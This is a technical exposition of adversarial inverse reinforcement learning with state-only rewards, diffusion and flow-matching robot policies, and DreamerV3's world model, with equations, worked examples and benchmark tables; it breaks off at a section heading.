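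Suppose an expert driver brakes for 80 percent of obstacles and swerves around the other 20 percent, while the learner does each half the time. A fully trained classifier has $f = \ln 0.8 = -0.22$ for braking and $\ln 0.2 = -1.61$ for swerving. The learner's reward is 0.47 for braking and -0.92 for swerving, so it starts to brake more. Once it brakes 80 percent of the time, $D$ is 0.5 for both actions, as in GAIL, and both rewards are zero. But $f$ is still higher for braking by the same margin, and another agent can train on $f$.

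### A reward that only copies the expert

In general, the unrestricted $f$ converges to $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, the log-probability of the expert's own choice. For a soft-optimal expert this equals the *advantage*, which compares an action's value with the value of the state as a whole:

$$\log \pi_E(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s).$$

An agent that optimizes the advantage in the training environment will behave like the expert. It may choose poor actions in an environment with different dynamics, because the advantage scores each action by how well it worked under the training dynamics.

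Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states. From $S$, action $a$ leads to $A$ and action $b$ leads to $B$, and the agent returns to $S$ from either one. The true reward is 1 at $A$ and -1 at $B$, but a reward of 1 for choosing $a$ and -1 for choosing $b$, regardless of state, explains the same behavior equally well. If the two actions swap destinations, an agent with the true reward switches to $b$ and keeps visiting $A$, while an agent with the other reward keeps choosing $a$ and receives 1 each time, even though it now ends up at $B$.

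### Potential-based shaping

The two rewards in that example differ by a kind of change that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had identified long before. Assign each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward to

$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

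$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left( \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

All trajectories from the same starting state gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy does not change. In the three-place example, which has no discounting, the potential is 1 at $A$, -1 at $B$ and 0 at $S$.

Engineers use this *potential-based shaping* to speed up reinforcement learning by giving an agent credit for getting closer to a goal. Carelessly designed credit can teach the wrong behavior. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an agent learning to ride a bicycle that went around in circles to collect such credit. With a potential, an agent that returns to where it began loses the credit it gained. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward except rescaling may alter the best policy unless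 one knows more about the environment.

Demonstrations that fit one reward also fit all its shaped versions, so IRL cannot use them to identify the true reward. The advantage is a shaped reward, with the value function $V$ as the potential. AIRL's unrestricted $f$ therefore mixes the true reward with values that depend on the training dynamics.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

To undo the mixing, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into two learned functions:

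$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The function $h$ absorbs the shaping. After training, the user discards $h$ and keeps $g$ as the reward. Because $g$ depends only on the state, it can't give points for the choice of $a$ itself. In the three-place example, it has to score $A$ above $B$, which remains correct when the paths change.

Their theorem says that, if training reaches the best possible $f$, then

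$$g(s) = r(s) + \text{constant}, \qquad h(s) = V(s) + \text{constant},$$

provided that the true reward depends only on the state and that the dynamics are deterministic and *decomposable*. The first condition excludes tasks in which the action itself matters, such as driving with as little fuel as possible.

Decomposability requires that chains of links connect all the states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. For example, a robot on a circular track of six numbered cells might have to move one cell left or right at every step. Each move takes it from an even cell to an odd one or the reverse, so nothing links the two groups. A learner could add 5 points to every even cell and subtract 5 from every odd one without changing the robot's best behavior, because the robot always alternates between the groups. But a new robot that can stand still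 might stay on an even cell and collect the extra 5 points at every step. If the original robot could also stand still, each cell would lead to itself and its neighbors, and the condition would hold.

The proof uses the fact that $f$ equals the advantage at the optimum, so $g(s) - h(s) + \gamma h(s')$ must equal $r(s) - V(s) + \gamma V(s')$ for every possible step. For any given state $s$, $h - V$ must therefore have the same value at every possible next state $s'$. Because the links connect all states in the environment, $h - V$ is constant everywhere, and therefore $g - r$ is too.

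### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues started with small random problems that had 16 states, 4 actions and a reward of 1 for acting in one particular state. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, while a version whose $g$ could also depend on the action learned a shaped reward.

They then tested transfer on two simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to go around the left side of a wall to reach a goal in a small maze. In the test, the wall had moved so that the only way was around the right. In the second, a four-legged robot called the ant learned to run forward, and in the test version its two front legs were shrunken and disabled. A motor command to the disabled joints produces about 1/150 of the normal turning force (Arnob, 2020, *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). They used each inferred reward to train a new policy in the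 changed environment. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, reward depends on state and action | -40.2 | -44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | -41.8 | -43.4 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | -31.2 | -41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | -8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy, used without retraining | -29.9 | -58.8 |
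| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | -8.45 | 315.5 |

The two AIRL rows give the best evidence for the theory. Both versions were trained again in the new environment, but only one had a reward that could depend on the action. The point followed its old path into the wall with the action-dependent reward, but did almost as well with the state-only reward as with the true one. With the state-only reward, the ant learned a new gait, turning to face forward and crawling on its hind legs, but scored only about 41 percent as much as an ant trained on the true reward.

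GAIL's scores are harder to interpret because its policy was not trained in the new environment, while AIRL's policies were. The table therefore shows that an old policy fails without retraining, but not how a cloned or GAIL policy would do with the same amount of new experience and some signal to learn from.

Other researchers have obtained similar results with state-only AIRL. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports scores of -8.07 in the maze and 175.5 for the ant, and *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports -8.87 and 111.7. The maze result is very stable across studies, and the ant result is less so. Both tasks are fairly easy for reward inference, since the goal is to reach a place or to move forward. In the original study, a linear function was enough for $g$.

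Fu and colleagues also compared the methods on ordinary benchmarks, where the environment stays the same. Each method received 50 demonstrations.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Swimmer | Ant | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1811.2 | 141.1 | 1537.9 | -179.6 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | 1839.8 | 139.1 | 1238.6 | -204.7 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 891.9 | 136.4 | 1089.3 | -221.5 |
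| GAIL | 1642.8 | 140.2 | 1358.7 | -226.0 |
| GAN-GCL | -670.7 | -10.6 | 460.6 | -261.5 |
| Random actions | -988.4 | -11.5 | -108.1 | -654.5 |

AIRL and GAIL are roughly tied, which counts against the view that inferring a reward is an inefficient way to learn a policy. But GAIL also needs interaction with the environment, and the comparison did not include behavioral cloning, which needs none. The version of AIRL that ties with GAIL is also the one whose reward failed in the maze. Making the reward depend only on the state lowered the score only slightly on three of the tasks, but halved it on the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot. Someone who uses AIRL may therefore have to choose between a reward that transfers and the best imitation.

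### When does the recovery hold?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a gap in the decomposability condition. Their example has three states. From the middle state, the agent stays or moves to either outer state, each with probability one third, and the outer states are dead ends. All three states are linked, yet behavior may not reveal what the dead ends are worth. The example works if chance decides where the agent goes, but it does not refute the recovery theorem, which assumes deterministic dynamics. Under that assumption, the agent chooses which dead end to enter, and how often it chooses each one is evidence of that state's worth.

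As a replacement, they proposed a condition on the matrix $P$ of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy:

$$\operatorname{rank}(P - I) = |\mathcal{S}| - 1,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states. Roughly, this means that the expert always ends up in the same part of the environment, wherever it starts. But the condition can't be sufficient. The robot on the circular track satisfies it as long as the robot sometimes moves each way, and the spurious points on even cells remain undetectable. The matrix averages over the expert's actions, whereas the information about the reward lies in the differences between them.

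*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) argues that large environments almost always satisfy the rank condition. It treats the transition matrix as random, so that any state can lead to any other, and extends the result to cases where the positions of some obstacles are known. Random transitions are a weak basis for conclusions about robots, which can only move from one position to nearby ones. Neither analysis removes the need for a suitable environment, and users often can't check whether theirs is suitable because they don't know its dynamics.

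### Reusing old experience

The original AIRL updates its policy with fresh experience in every round. Off-policy algorithms reuse stored experience, so they need much less interaction with the environment. Arnob combined AIRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that maximizes reward plus the policy's entropy.

Arnob also corrected a bias in how adversarial methods handle the end of an episode. Many implementations give zero reward for everything after the end. GAIL's reward is always positive, so an agent can gain by merely staying alive, and with an always negative reward it would gain by ending the episode early. The correction, which comes from an off-policy relative of GAIL called discriminator-actor-critic, learns a reward $r_{\text{end}}$ for the state of having finished and counts it forever:

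$$R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{end}}}{1 - \gamma}.$$

AIRL's training reward can be positive or negative, which helps. But the unknown constant in $g$ can cause the same problem, because a constant bonus per step changes the best policy if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts.

Off-policy AIRL imitated well with less interaction, but its rewards transferred less reliably. In the maze, Arnob could use the reward to train a new policy, though results varied widely. This failed with the disabled ant. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. On four simulated robots, AIRL with SAC learned faster than AIRL with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that uses fresh experience, and performed nearly as well as the expert. But its rewards worked poorly in new environments.

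They therefore used PPO to infer the reward and SAC to train the new policy. They tested this combination on three changes of maze and two changes to the ant, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. In all five cases, the new policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, and better than a cloned policy transferred without retraining. The combination reduced interaction only when training the new policy. Inferring the reward still took about 4 million steps in the maze and 9 million for the ant.

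The reason for the pattern is less clear. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the entropy bonus in SAC, which in their derivation adds a term to the inferred reward that depends on the expert's policy and thus on the old dynamics. But they assume that the expert maximizes reward alone while the learner maximizes reward plus entropy. Fu and colleagues assume that both maximize reward plus entropy, and the extra term then cancels. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou recommend the same combination, but because off-policy methods learn from the actions of outdated policies, which makes the inferred reward less stable.

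## Diffusion policies

A diffusion policy is a form of behavioral cloning, so training it requires neither the planning of MaxEnt IRL nor the trial runs of AIRL. It starts with random numbers and corrects them repeatedly until they form a plausible sequence of actions, whereas a regression policy, which is a simpler kind of cloned policy, computes a single answer from the camera images. Chi and colleagues adapted the idea from image generators, which turn random pixels into pictures in the same way.

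### Adding noise and removing it

Each training example consists of an action chunk $A^0$ that an expert carried out and the observations $O$ from just before it, such as camera images and the position of the robot's arm. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a recorded pair of $O$ and $A^0$.
2. Pick a noise level $k$ between 1 and $K$ (usually 100), and draw random noise $\varepsilon^k$. Higher levels mean larger noise.
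3. Give the network the noisy chunk $A^0 + \varepsilon^k$, the observations and the level.
4. Adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ so that its output, $\varepsilon_\theta$, comes closer to the noise.

The loss is the average squared error of the network's guess:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \left\| \varepsilon^k - \varepsilon_\theta(O, A^0 + \varepsilon^k, k) \right\|^2 \,\right].$$

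To separate the noise from the actions, the network has to learn what experts do in each situation. If the images show a cup on the left and the noisy chunk moves the arm to the right, the rightward motion is probably noise.

At run time there is no expert chunk to start from. The policy draws a chunk $A^K$ of pure noise and then applies the following update for $k = K, K-1, \dots, 1$:

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha_k \left( A^k - \eta_k\, \varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \xi^k \right).$$

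Here $\eta_k$ sets how much of the predicted noise to remove, $\alpha_k$ rescales the result, and $\xi^k$ is a small amount of fresh noise. The last update yields the chunk that the robot executes. The program processes the camera images once per chunk and repeats only the denoising, which saves a lot of computation.

### An obstacle with two ways around it

Suppose experts steer around an obstacle at position 0, passing at -1 half the time and at +1 the other half. A regression policy that outputs $u$ has an average squared error of

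$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(u+1)^2 = u^2 + 1,$$

which is smallest at $u = 0$. The policy therefore drives into the obstacle, although no expert ever did.

Now add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an expert's action $a$, and call the result $x$. The best estimate of the original action, in terms of squared error, is its average given $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid x] = \frac{e^{x/\sigma^2} - e^{-x/\sigma^2}}{e^{x/\sigma^2} + e^{-x/\sigma^2}} = \tanh\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

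If $x = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the original action was +1 with probability 91.7 percent and -1 with probability 8.3 percent, so the estimate is 0.83. The predicted noise is -0.53, and removing it moves the action from 0.3 to 0.83. A second step at $\sigma = 0.25$ brings it to 1.00. From $x = -0.3$, the same two steps lead to -1.

The steps need to start with heavy noise and reduce it gradually. At $\sigma = 2$, the estimate for $x = 0.3$ is 0.07, close to the regression policy's output, because so much noise hides which side the expert chose. The sampler therefore removes only part of the predicted noise at first, and the sample settles on a side as the noise level falls.

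The denoiser minimizes a squared error too, so it also averages. The policy can choose a side because its starting point is random. If a sampler started at exactly 0 and added no fresh noise, it would stay at 0 and crash. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An et al., 2026) makes the same point about the random starting point in flow matching, a close relative of diffusion.

The predicted noise also equals $-\sigma^2$ times the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy action, so each step moves toward actions that experts took more often. Implicit behavioral cloning instead learns a number for every action, and turning those numbers into probabilities requires a normalizing constant $Z$, as in MaxEnt IRL. Diffusion avoids computing $Z$, which does not depend on the action and so drops out of the gradient. Chi and colleagues credit this for the stable training of their policies.

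### Action chunks

A diffusion policy has three time horizons. The *observation horizon* is the number of recent observations it receives, the *prediction horizon* is the number of actions in each chunk it generates, and the *execution horizon* is the number of those actions the robot carries out before the policy generates a new chunk from new observations. Chi and colleagues set these to 2, 16 and 8 in most of their experiments with a convolutional network, so the robot carried out half of each chunk and discarded the rest. When pushing a real block, it received ten commands a second and carried out six per chunk, so it replanned every 0.6 seconds.

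Chunks help a policy commit to a choice. If a robot in front of the obstacle chose a side independently at each of eight steps, with both sides equally likely each time, it would have only a 1 in 128 chance of choosing the same side throughout, and it would probably jitter. A chunk contains all eight actions, so the policy can choose among whole maneuvers. Chunks also help with pauses, such as when a person pouring sauce holds the ladle still while it fills. A policy that predicts one step at a time can learn from such pauses to hold still forever.

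A longer execution horizon makes the policy slower to react to surprises. Chi and colleagues found that eight steps worked best on most tasks. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes chunking as a predominant strategy in current robot policies, used to keep actions consistent and limit compounding error.

A policy that predicts chunks also has to learn something about the dynamics, as Chi and colleagues show for linear systems. Suppose an expert's action is always minus half the distance to a target, and each action moves the robot by exactly its value. From a distance of 8, the expert's actions are -4, -2 and -1. To predict the second action, the network must account for the first one halving the distance. If a slippery floor later halves the effect of every action, the robot will still be 6 away after the first action, and the expert would choose -3, but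 the chunk still contains -2. The policy can correct this only when it next observes the scene.

The repeated steps take time. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that diffusion-based control usually needs 5 to 100 network evaluations per action, compared with one for a conventional policy. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 steps but used a faster sampling method that needed only 10, which took 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Each run produces several actions, but they acknowledged that this might still be too slow for tasks that need very rapid control.

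### The original results

Chi and colleagues tested diffusion policies on 15 tasks: eight in simulation, four with a real robot arm and three with two real arms. They reported an average improvement of 46.9 percent, measured relative to the best earlier method and on the simulated tasks alone. A few large gains can raise this average considerably. On the hardest measure in a simulated kitchen, for example, success rose from 44 to 99 percent, a relative gain of 125 percent.

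The table shows success rates on the real tasks, mostly from about 20 trials each. The baseline is a recurrent network that outputs a mixture of bell curves.

| Real task | Diffusion policy | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block onto a target | 95% | 20% |
| Turn a mug over and align its handle | 90% | 0% |
| Pour sauce onto pizza dough | 79% | 0% |
| Spread the sauce | 100% | 0% |
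| Use a hand-cranked egg beater (two arms) | 55% | Not tested |
| Unroll a mat (two arms) | 75% | Not tested |
| Fold a shirt (two arms) | 75% | Not tested |

These differences are large for policies that learn from the same kind of data, though the baseline for the mug task trained on only a subset of the demonstrations.

The physical disturbance tests were more informal. The experimenters covered the camera, shifted the block during a push, and moved the block after the robot had finished pushing and was heading to a parking area. In the last case, the robot turned back, corrected the block and left again, which no demonstration had shown. Chi and colleagues suggested that a diffusion policy may be able to produce new behavior in response to unfamiliar observations. But they had started the demonstrations by pushing or tossing the block to random positions, so a displaced block was familiar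 even if the sequence of events was not. In some of the scored trials, the two-armed robot missed its first grasp of the mat and got stuck repeating the same motion instead of recovering.

Chi and colleagues attributed much of the improvement to *multimodality*, meaning that demonstrations often contain several distinct good actions for the same situation. When pushing the T-shaped block, for example, the robot could go around it on either side. The diffusion policy used both routes across attempts but kept to one within each, while the recurrent network favored one side. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multimodality, because a mixture of bell curves can also represent two options and the two policies had different network architectures.

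### Testing the usual explanation

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) ran a better-controlled comparison on 28 benchmarks. It studied flow matching, in which the network learns the direction from a noisy chunk to the expert's chunk and the sampler follows that direction in small steps. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026) notes that for the usual kind of noise, predicting this direction is mathematically equivalent to predicting the noise, so the findings probably apply to diffusion too.

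For each flow policy, Pan and colleagues built a regression policy with the same architecture by fixing the noise input at zero. When each method used its best architecture, the two performed about equally on most benchmarks. Flow policies were more than 5 percent better on only a handful of tasks, all of which required high precision. The largest gap was on Tool-Hang, where a simulated robot must make a precise insertion. Averaged over three architectures, flow policies succeeded there in 78 percent of attempts and regression policies in 58 percent.

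Architecture often mattered more than the choice between flow and regression. On Tool-Hang, the best version of the regression policy scored 31 percent with one architecture and 73 percent with another, while a flow policy with the second architecture scored 87 percent. Earlier studies had often used the newer architectures only for generative policies, which sample from a distribution of actions, so some of the reported gains may have come from the architecture.

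Pan and colleagues also checked whether the flow policies had learned separate options. In the obstacle example, the average of many samples is close to 0, so a robot that executed the average would crash, as would one that started its sampler from zero noise. They tried both averaging and zero noise on three tasks, including two that researchers had often cited as multimodal.

| Task | Random starting noise | Zero starting noise | Average of 64 samples |
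|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (the block task) | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Tool-Hang | 80% | 78% | 76% |

The losses are so small that the sampled actions can't have fallen into groups as different as left and right. Pan and colleagues think this is because demonstrations are sparse. Two people rarely face exactly the same scene, so the data seldom contain conflicting actions for one observation. If one driver approaches the obstacle slightly to the left and another slightly to the right, a regression policy can learn to pass on a different side for each view instead of averaging the two actions. In the kitchen task, regression policies completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as flow policies did.

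In another test, Pan and colleagues removed the variation from the demonstrations. They ran a trained flow policy on Tool-Hang without randomness and trained new policies on recordings of its behavior. Flow still did better, with 72 percent against 64. They rightly concluded that multimodality cannot explain the whole gap, but the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 8, so hidden variation in the human demonstrations may explain much of the original gap. The recordings may also have been easier to imitate because they came from a neural network rather than a person.

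### What the repeated steps contribute

Pan and colleagues credit the remaining advantage to a combination of two ingredients: noise during training, and several steps of computation that each have their own training target. To test this, they designed a policy with only two steps and no randomness at run time. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, \left\| \pi(O, 0, 0) - a \right\|^2 + \left\| \pi(O,\, 0.9a + 0.1z,\, 0.9) - a \right\|^2 \,\right],$$

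where $a$ is the expert's action chunk, $z$ is random noise, and the last input tells the network which step it is performing. The first term is ordinary regression. The second trains the network to clean up a slightly noisy copy of the expert's chunk. At run time, the network makes a first guess, multiplies it by 0.9 and passes it through the second step for correction.

This policy scored 80 percent on Tool-Hang and roughly matched the flow policies on the other tasks, with two network evaluations instead of nine. Removing either the noise or the second step lowered the score to 54 percent. When the first step had no training target of its own, the score fell to 42 percent. The noise seems to matter because the second step has to learn to handle the first step's imperfect guesses.

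The two-step policy does not learn a distribution of actions, so it cannot choose between two options. In the obstacle example, its first guess would be 0, and the correction would leave it there by symmetry. Its good results are therefore further evidence that the benchmarks rarely require such a choice.

The regression, flow and two-step policies made similar errors on held-out demonstrations, so predictive accuracy doesn't explain why regression performed differently. When Pan and colleagues disturbed the robot so that it saw unfamiliar situations, however, the flow and two-step policies chose actions closer to combinations of what experts did in nearby situations than regression did. They call this *manifold adherence*. It could plausibly improve control, since a robot that has drifted slightly off course still needs sensible actions. But they could not explain why repeated steps have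 this effect, and they present the link to precision as a conjecture.

A competing account traces the advantage to the loss function. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) argues that squared-error regression assumes all prediction errors have the same typical size, which unbalances the training signal, and that denoising reduces the problem. Its alternative policies perform well in a single step. If that result holds widely, repeated steps can close the gap but are not necessary. The study does not connect the prediction errors it analyzes to failures of control, so it remains unclear which account is correct. In both accounts, multimodality is not the main reason for the advantage on common benchmarks.

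### When the choice is real

Some tasks do contain distinct options. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) estimated how many by grouping the action chunks that experts used in similar situations. Five common simulation benchmarks averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 options per situation, and regression remained competitive on them. The researchers then recorded demonstrations in which a surgical robot could grasp tissue in either of two ways. The estimate for this task was 2.3 with chunks of 30 actions, and a regression policy averaged the two grasps and never succeeded.

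One of the other policies also lost an option during training and always used the same grasp, yet it succeeded 85 percent of the time. A robot needs only one good way around an obstacle, so it may not matter whether it reproduces all the experts' choices. Losing options becomes a problem if something later blocks the remaining one.

Generative policies can also produce actions that fall between options. If a network that maps noise smoothly to actions can output both -1 and +1, it must also output 0 for some noise values, which leads into the obstacle. A sharper transition makes these values rarer. On two simulated navigation tasks with 16 routes each, the generative policies that Datres and colleagues tested found nearly all the routes but completed only 37 to 52 percent of their attempts.

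Several designs therefore limit the randomness. Jia and colleagues start the sampler from a mixture of noise and the robot's recent actions, and their network learns to use more noise where demonstrations diverge, such as at a junction. On four real tasks, they reported a 16.67 percent improvement in average success over ordinary flow matching and 83.2 percent less delay. In simulated driving, *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) found that a basic diffusion policy could represent both left and right turns but behaved inconsistently when it had no route to follow. To address this, it also trained part of the network on ordinary regression.

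### Action heads in robot foundation models

A robot foundation model is a large network that developers train on many tasks, and often on many kinds of robot, so that others can adapt it. Most are *vision-language-action models*, which developers build by taking a network already trained on images and text and training it further on robot demonstrations. The original network processes the camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt", and an added *action head* turns the result into motion.

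Many of these heads use diffusion or flow matching. Gao and colleagues describe CogACT, which attaches a diffusion network to a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and RDT-1B, a diffusion model with 1.2 billion parameters for two-armed robots. π0, whose tasks include folding laundry and assembling boxes, and GR00T N1, which controls a humanoid, use flow-matching heads. Such models can process the scene once and rerun only the smaller head, which reduces the computation needed for sampling. In GR00T N1, the vision-language part also runs more slowly than the action head.

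Other heads remain competitive. Some models convert actions into *tokens*, the units in which language models process text, and predict those. With similar training data, a version of π0 that does this matched the flow-matching version using about a fifth of the training computation, although it has to generate its tokens one at a time. Gao and colleagues report that regression and diffusion heads had similar average success on LIBERO, a collection of 130 simulated tasks. Pan and colleagues got more mixed results when they adapted π0 to LIBERO. On the benchmark's ten longest tasks, flow matching succeeded 81.6 percent of the time, their two-step policy 82.2 percent and squared-error regression 78.0 percent.

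These models can follow many instructions, but an instruction is just another observation for the policy, like a camera image. A policy can learn to fold a shirt when asked without inferring what the demonstrators counted as a well-folded shirt.

### What the policy doesn't record

Datres and colleagues list three reasons experts may act differently in the same situation: they have different styles, the choices are equally good, or something the robot cannot observe affects the decision. In the obstacle example, some drivers might pass on the left out of habit, because both sides are equally convenient, or because they have a delivery to make on that side. All three cases can produce the same recorded positions and the same diffusion policy.

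The differences matter when conditions change. If the left side becomes slow and muddy, drivers who had no preference should all go right, while those with a delivery on the left may still have a reason to go there. A policy that has learned only how often drivers went each way contains no information about which response is appropriate. The data are just as ambiguous for reward inference, but it has to represent a possible reason, which someone can then check or revise.

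The gradient inside a diffusion policy, which researchers call the *score*, points toward actions that experts took often. It does not show why the experts chose them. As *VINE* (2026) notes, demonstrations are not always optimal and do not directly align with reward, so some developers fine-tune diffusion policies with reinforcement learning and a separate reward.

If the expert is soft-optimal, the connection to reward is closer, because the log-probability of an action is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, the same advantage that AIRL's unrestricted function learns. Since $V$ does not depend on the action, a perfectly trained diffusion policy gives the gradient of $Q$ with respect to the action when the noise is nearly gone. This gradient shows which small changes to an action would have improved the expert's expected return. But $Q$ combines the reward with the dynamics of the demonstrations, and a diffusion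 policy has no equivalent of AIRL's second function to separate them.

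## DreamerV3 and imitation inside a world model

DreamerV3 uses one part of its network to predict where an action leads and another to predict the reward for getting there, while a diffusion policy mixes the two together. DreamerV3's reward comes from the environment, not from demonstrations. But an agent that can predict the results of its actions can practice without acting in the real environment, and researchers have found several ways to use expert demonstrations in that practice.

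### The world model

As the agent acts, it stores its experience in a *replay buffer*, which holds up to five million steps. Three neural networks train on samples from this buffer: the world model, a *critic* that estimates the return from each state, and an *actor*, which is the policy.

The world model is a *recurrent state-space model* with six parts. In the formulas below, $x_t$ is the current input, such as a camera image, $h_t$ is a memory of the past, and $z_t$ is a compact code for the present.

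| Part | Formula | Role in a car with a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | Updates the memory, which may include a cyclist now hidden behind a truck |
| Encoder | $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ | Compresses the current image into a code |
| Dynamics predictor | $\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$ | Guesses the code from memory, without the image |
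| Reward predictor | $\hat{r}_t \sim p(\hat{r}_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Estimates the reward |
| Continue predictor | $\hat{c}_t \sim p(\hat{c}_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Estimates whether the drive goes on or has ended, for instance in a crash |
| Decoder | $\hat{x}_t \sim p(\hat{x}_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Reconstructs the image from the code and the memory |

The memory and the code together form the model's state, $s_t$. The dynamics predictor lets the model run without a camera. Given a state and an action, the model updates the memory, predicts the next code and continues from the new state.

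Training minimizes three losses, to which Hafner and colleagues gave weights of 1, 1 and 0.1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\left(1,\ \text{KL}\left[\,\text{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\right]\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\left(1,\ \text{KL}\left[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, \text{sg}(p(z_t \mid h_t))\,\right]\right)$$

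KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and sg ("stop gradient") marks the distribution that the loss leaves unchanged. The prediction loss covers the image, the reward and the end of the episode. The dynamics loss moves the predictor's output toward the encoder's code. The representation loss moves the code toward the predictor's output, which makes codes easier to predict. Its weight is small because the easiest code to predict would be the same for every image, and so useless. The floor of 1 guards against the same failure. Once the KL divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), the dynamics and representation losses stop having any effect and training concentrates on the prediction loss.

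Rewards and sensor readings can be thousands of times larger in one task than in another. To use the same settings everywhere, DreamerV3 compresses sensor readings with the function

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1),$$

which turns 1,000 into 6.9 and -1,000 into -6.9 but barely changes 0.1. For rewards and returns, the network outputs probabilities for a set of bins, spaced exponentially between about minus and plus 485 million, and the prediction is their weighted average. The size of each training step then doesn't depend on the size of the reward.

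### Practice in imagination

Each imagined rollout starts from a state in the replay buffer. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next state and its reward, and the cycle repeats for about 16 steps. In Minecraft, where the agent acts 20 times a second, that is less than a second of play. Most rewards lie further ahead, so the critic estimates the return after the last step.

The *λ-return* combines the predicted rewards with the critic's estimates, $v$, working backward from the end of the rollout. In its standard form it is

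$$R_t^{\lambda} = r_t + \gamma c_t \left( (1-\lambda)\, v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}^{\lambda} \right), \qquad R_T^{\lambda} = v_T,$$

with $\gamma = 0.997$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. At $\lambda = 0$, each target would depend on one reward and the critic's next estimate. At $\lambda = 1$, it would use every reward in the rollout and only the critic's last estimate.

Suppose a short rollout passes through three states. The first step earns 0 and the second earns 1, and the critic values the states at 4, 4 and 5. The target for the last state is 5. For the middle state it is $1 + 0.997 \times 5 = 5.99$, and for the first it is $0.997 \times (0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times 5.99) = 5.87$. The return from the first action is therefore 1.87 higher than the critic's estimate.

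The critic trains to predict these targets, with the loss $-\sum_t \ln p(R_t^{\lambda} \mid s_t)$. The actor minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} = -\sum_t \left[ \text{sg}\!\left( \frac{R_t^{\lambda} - v_t}{\max(1, S)} \right) \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \eta\, H[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)] \right].$$

Actions that did better than the critic's estimate become more likely, and those that did worse become less likely. The entropy term $H$, with a small weight $\eta$ of 0.0003, keeps the actor trying alternatives. $S$ is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. Dividing by it keeps the amount of exploration about the same whether a game's scores are in the thousands or near 1, but the division never magnifies small returns. If the agent has not found any reward yet and all its estimated returns lie within 0.01 of each other, the differences are mostly noise, and dividing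 by 0.01 would multiply that noise by 100.

### Where the reward enters

The actor learns about its task only through the λ-returns, which add up the reward predictor's estimates of the environment's rewards. The critic also trains on the recorded rewards, with a smaller weight.

Now suppose the task has no reward, so the buffer records zero at every step. The world model still learns, because predicting images and codes doesn't require a reward. But the reward predictor and the critic both start at zero and stay there, so $R_t^{\lambda} - v_t$ is zero for every action. Only the entropy term is left, which pushes the actor toward choosing all actions equally often. Training would produce a random policy and a simulator of the situations that random actions lead to. Adding an expert's recordings to the buffer would improve the simulator but not the policy, because the actor's loss doesn't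 compare its actions with the expert's.

In tests on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct its inputs and much less on what the model learned from predicting rewards and values. Recordings without rewards can therefore train most of a world model, which is useful for imitation.

### What DreamerV3 achieved

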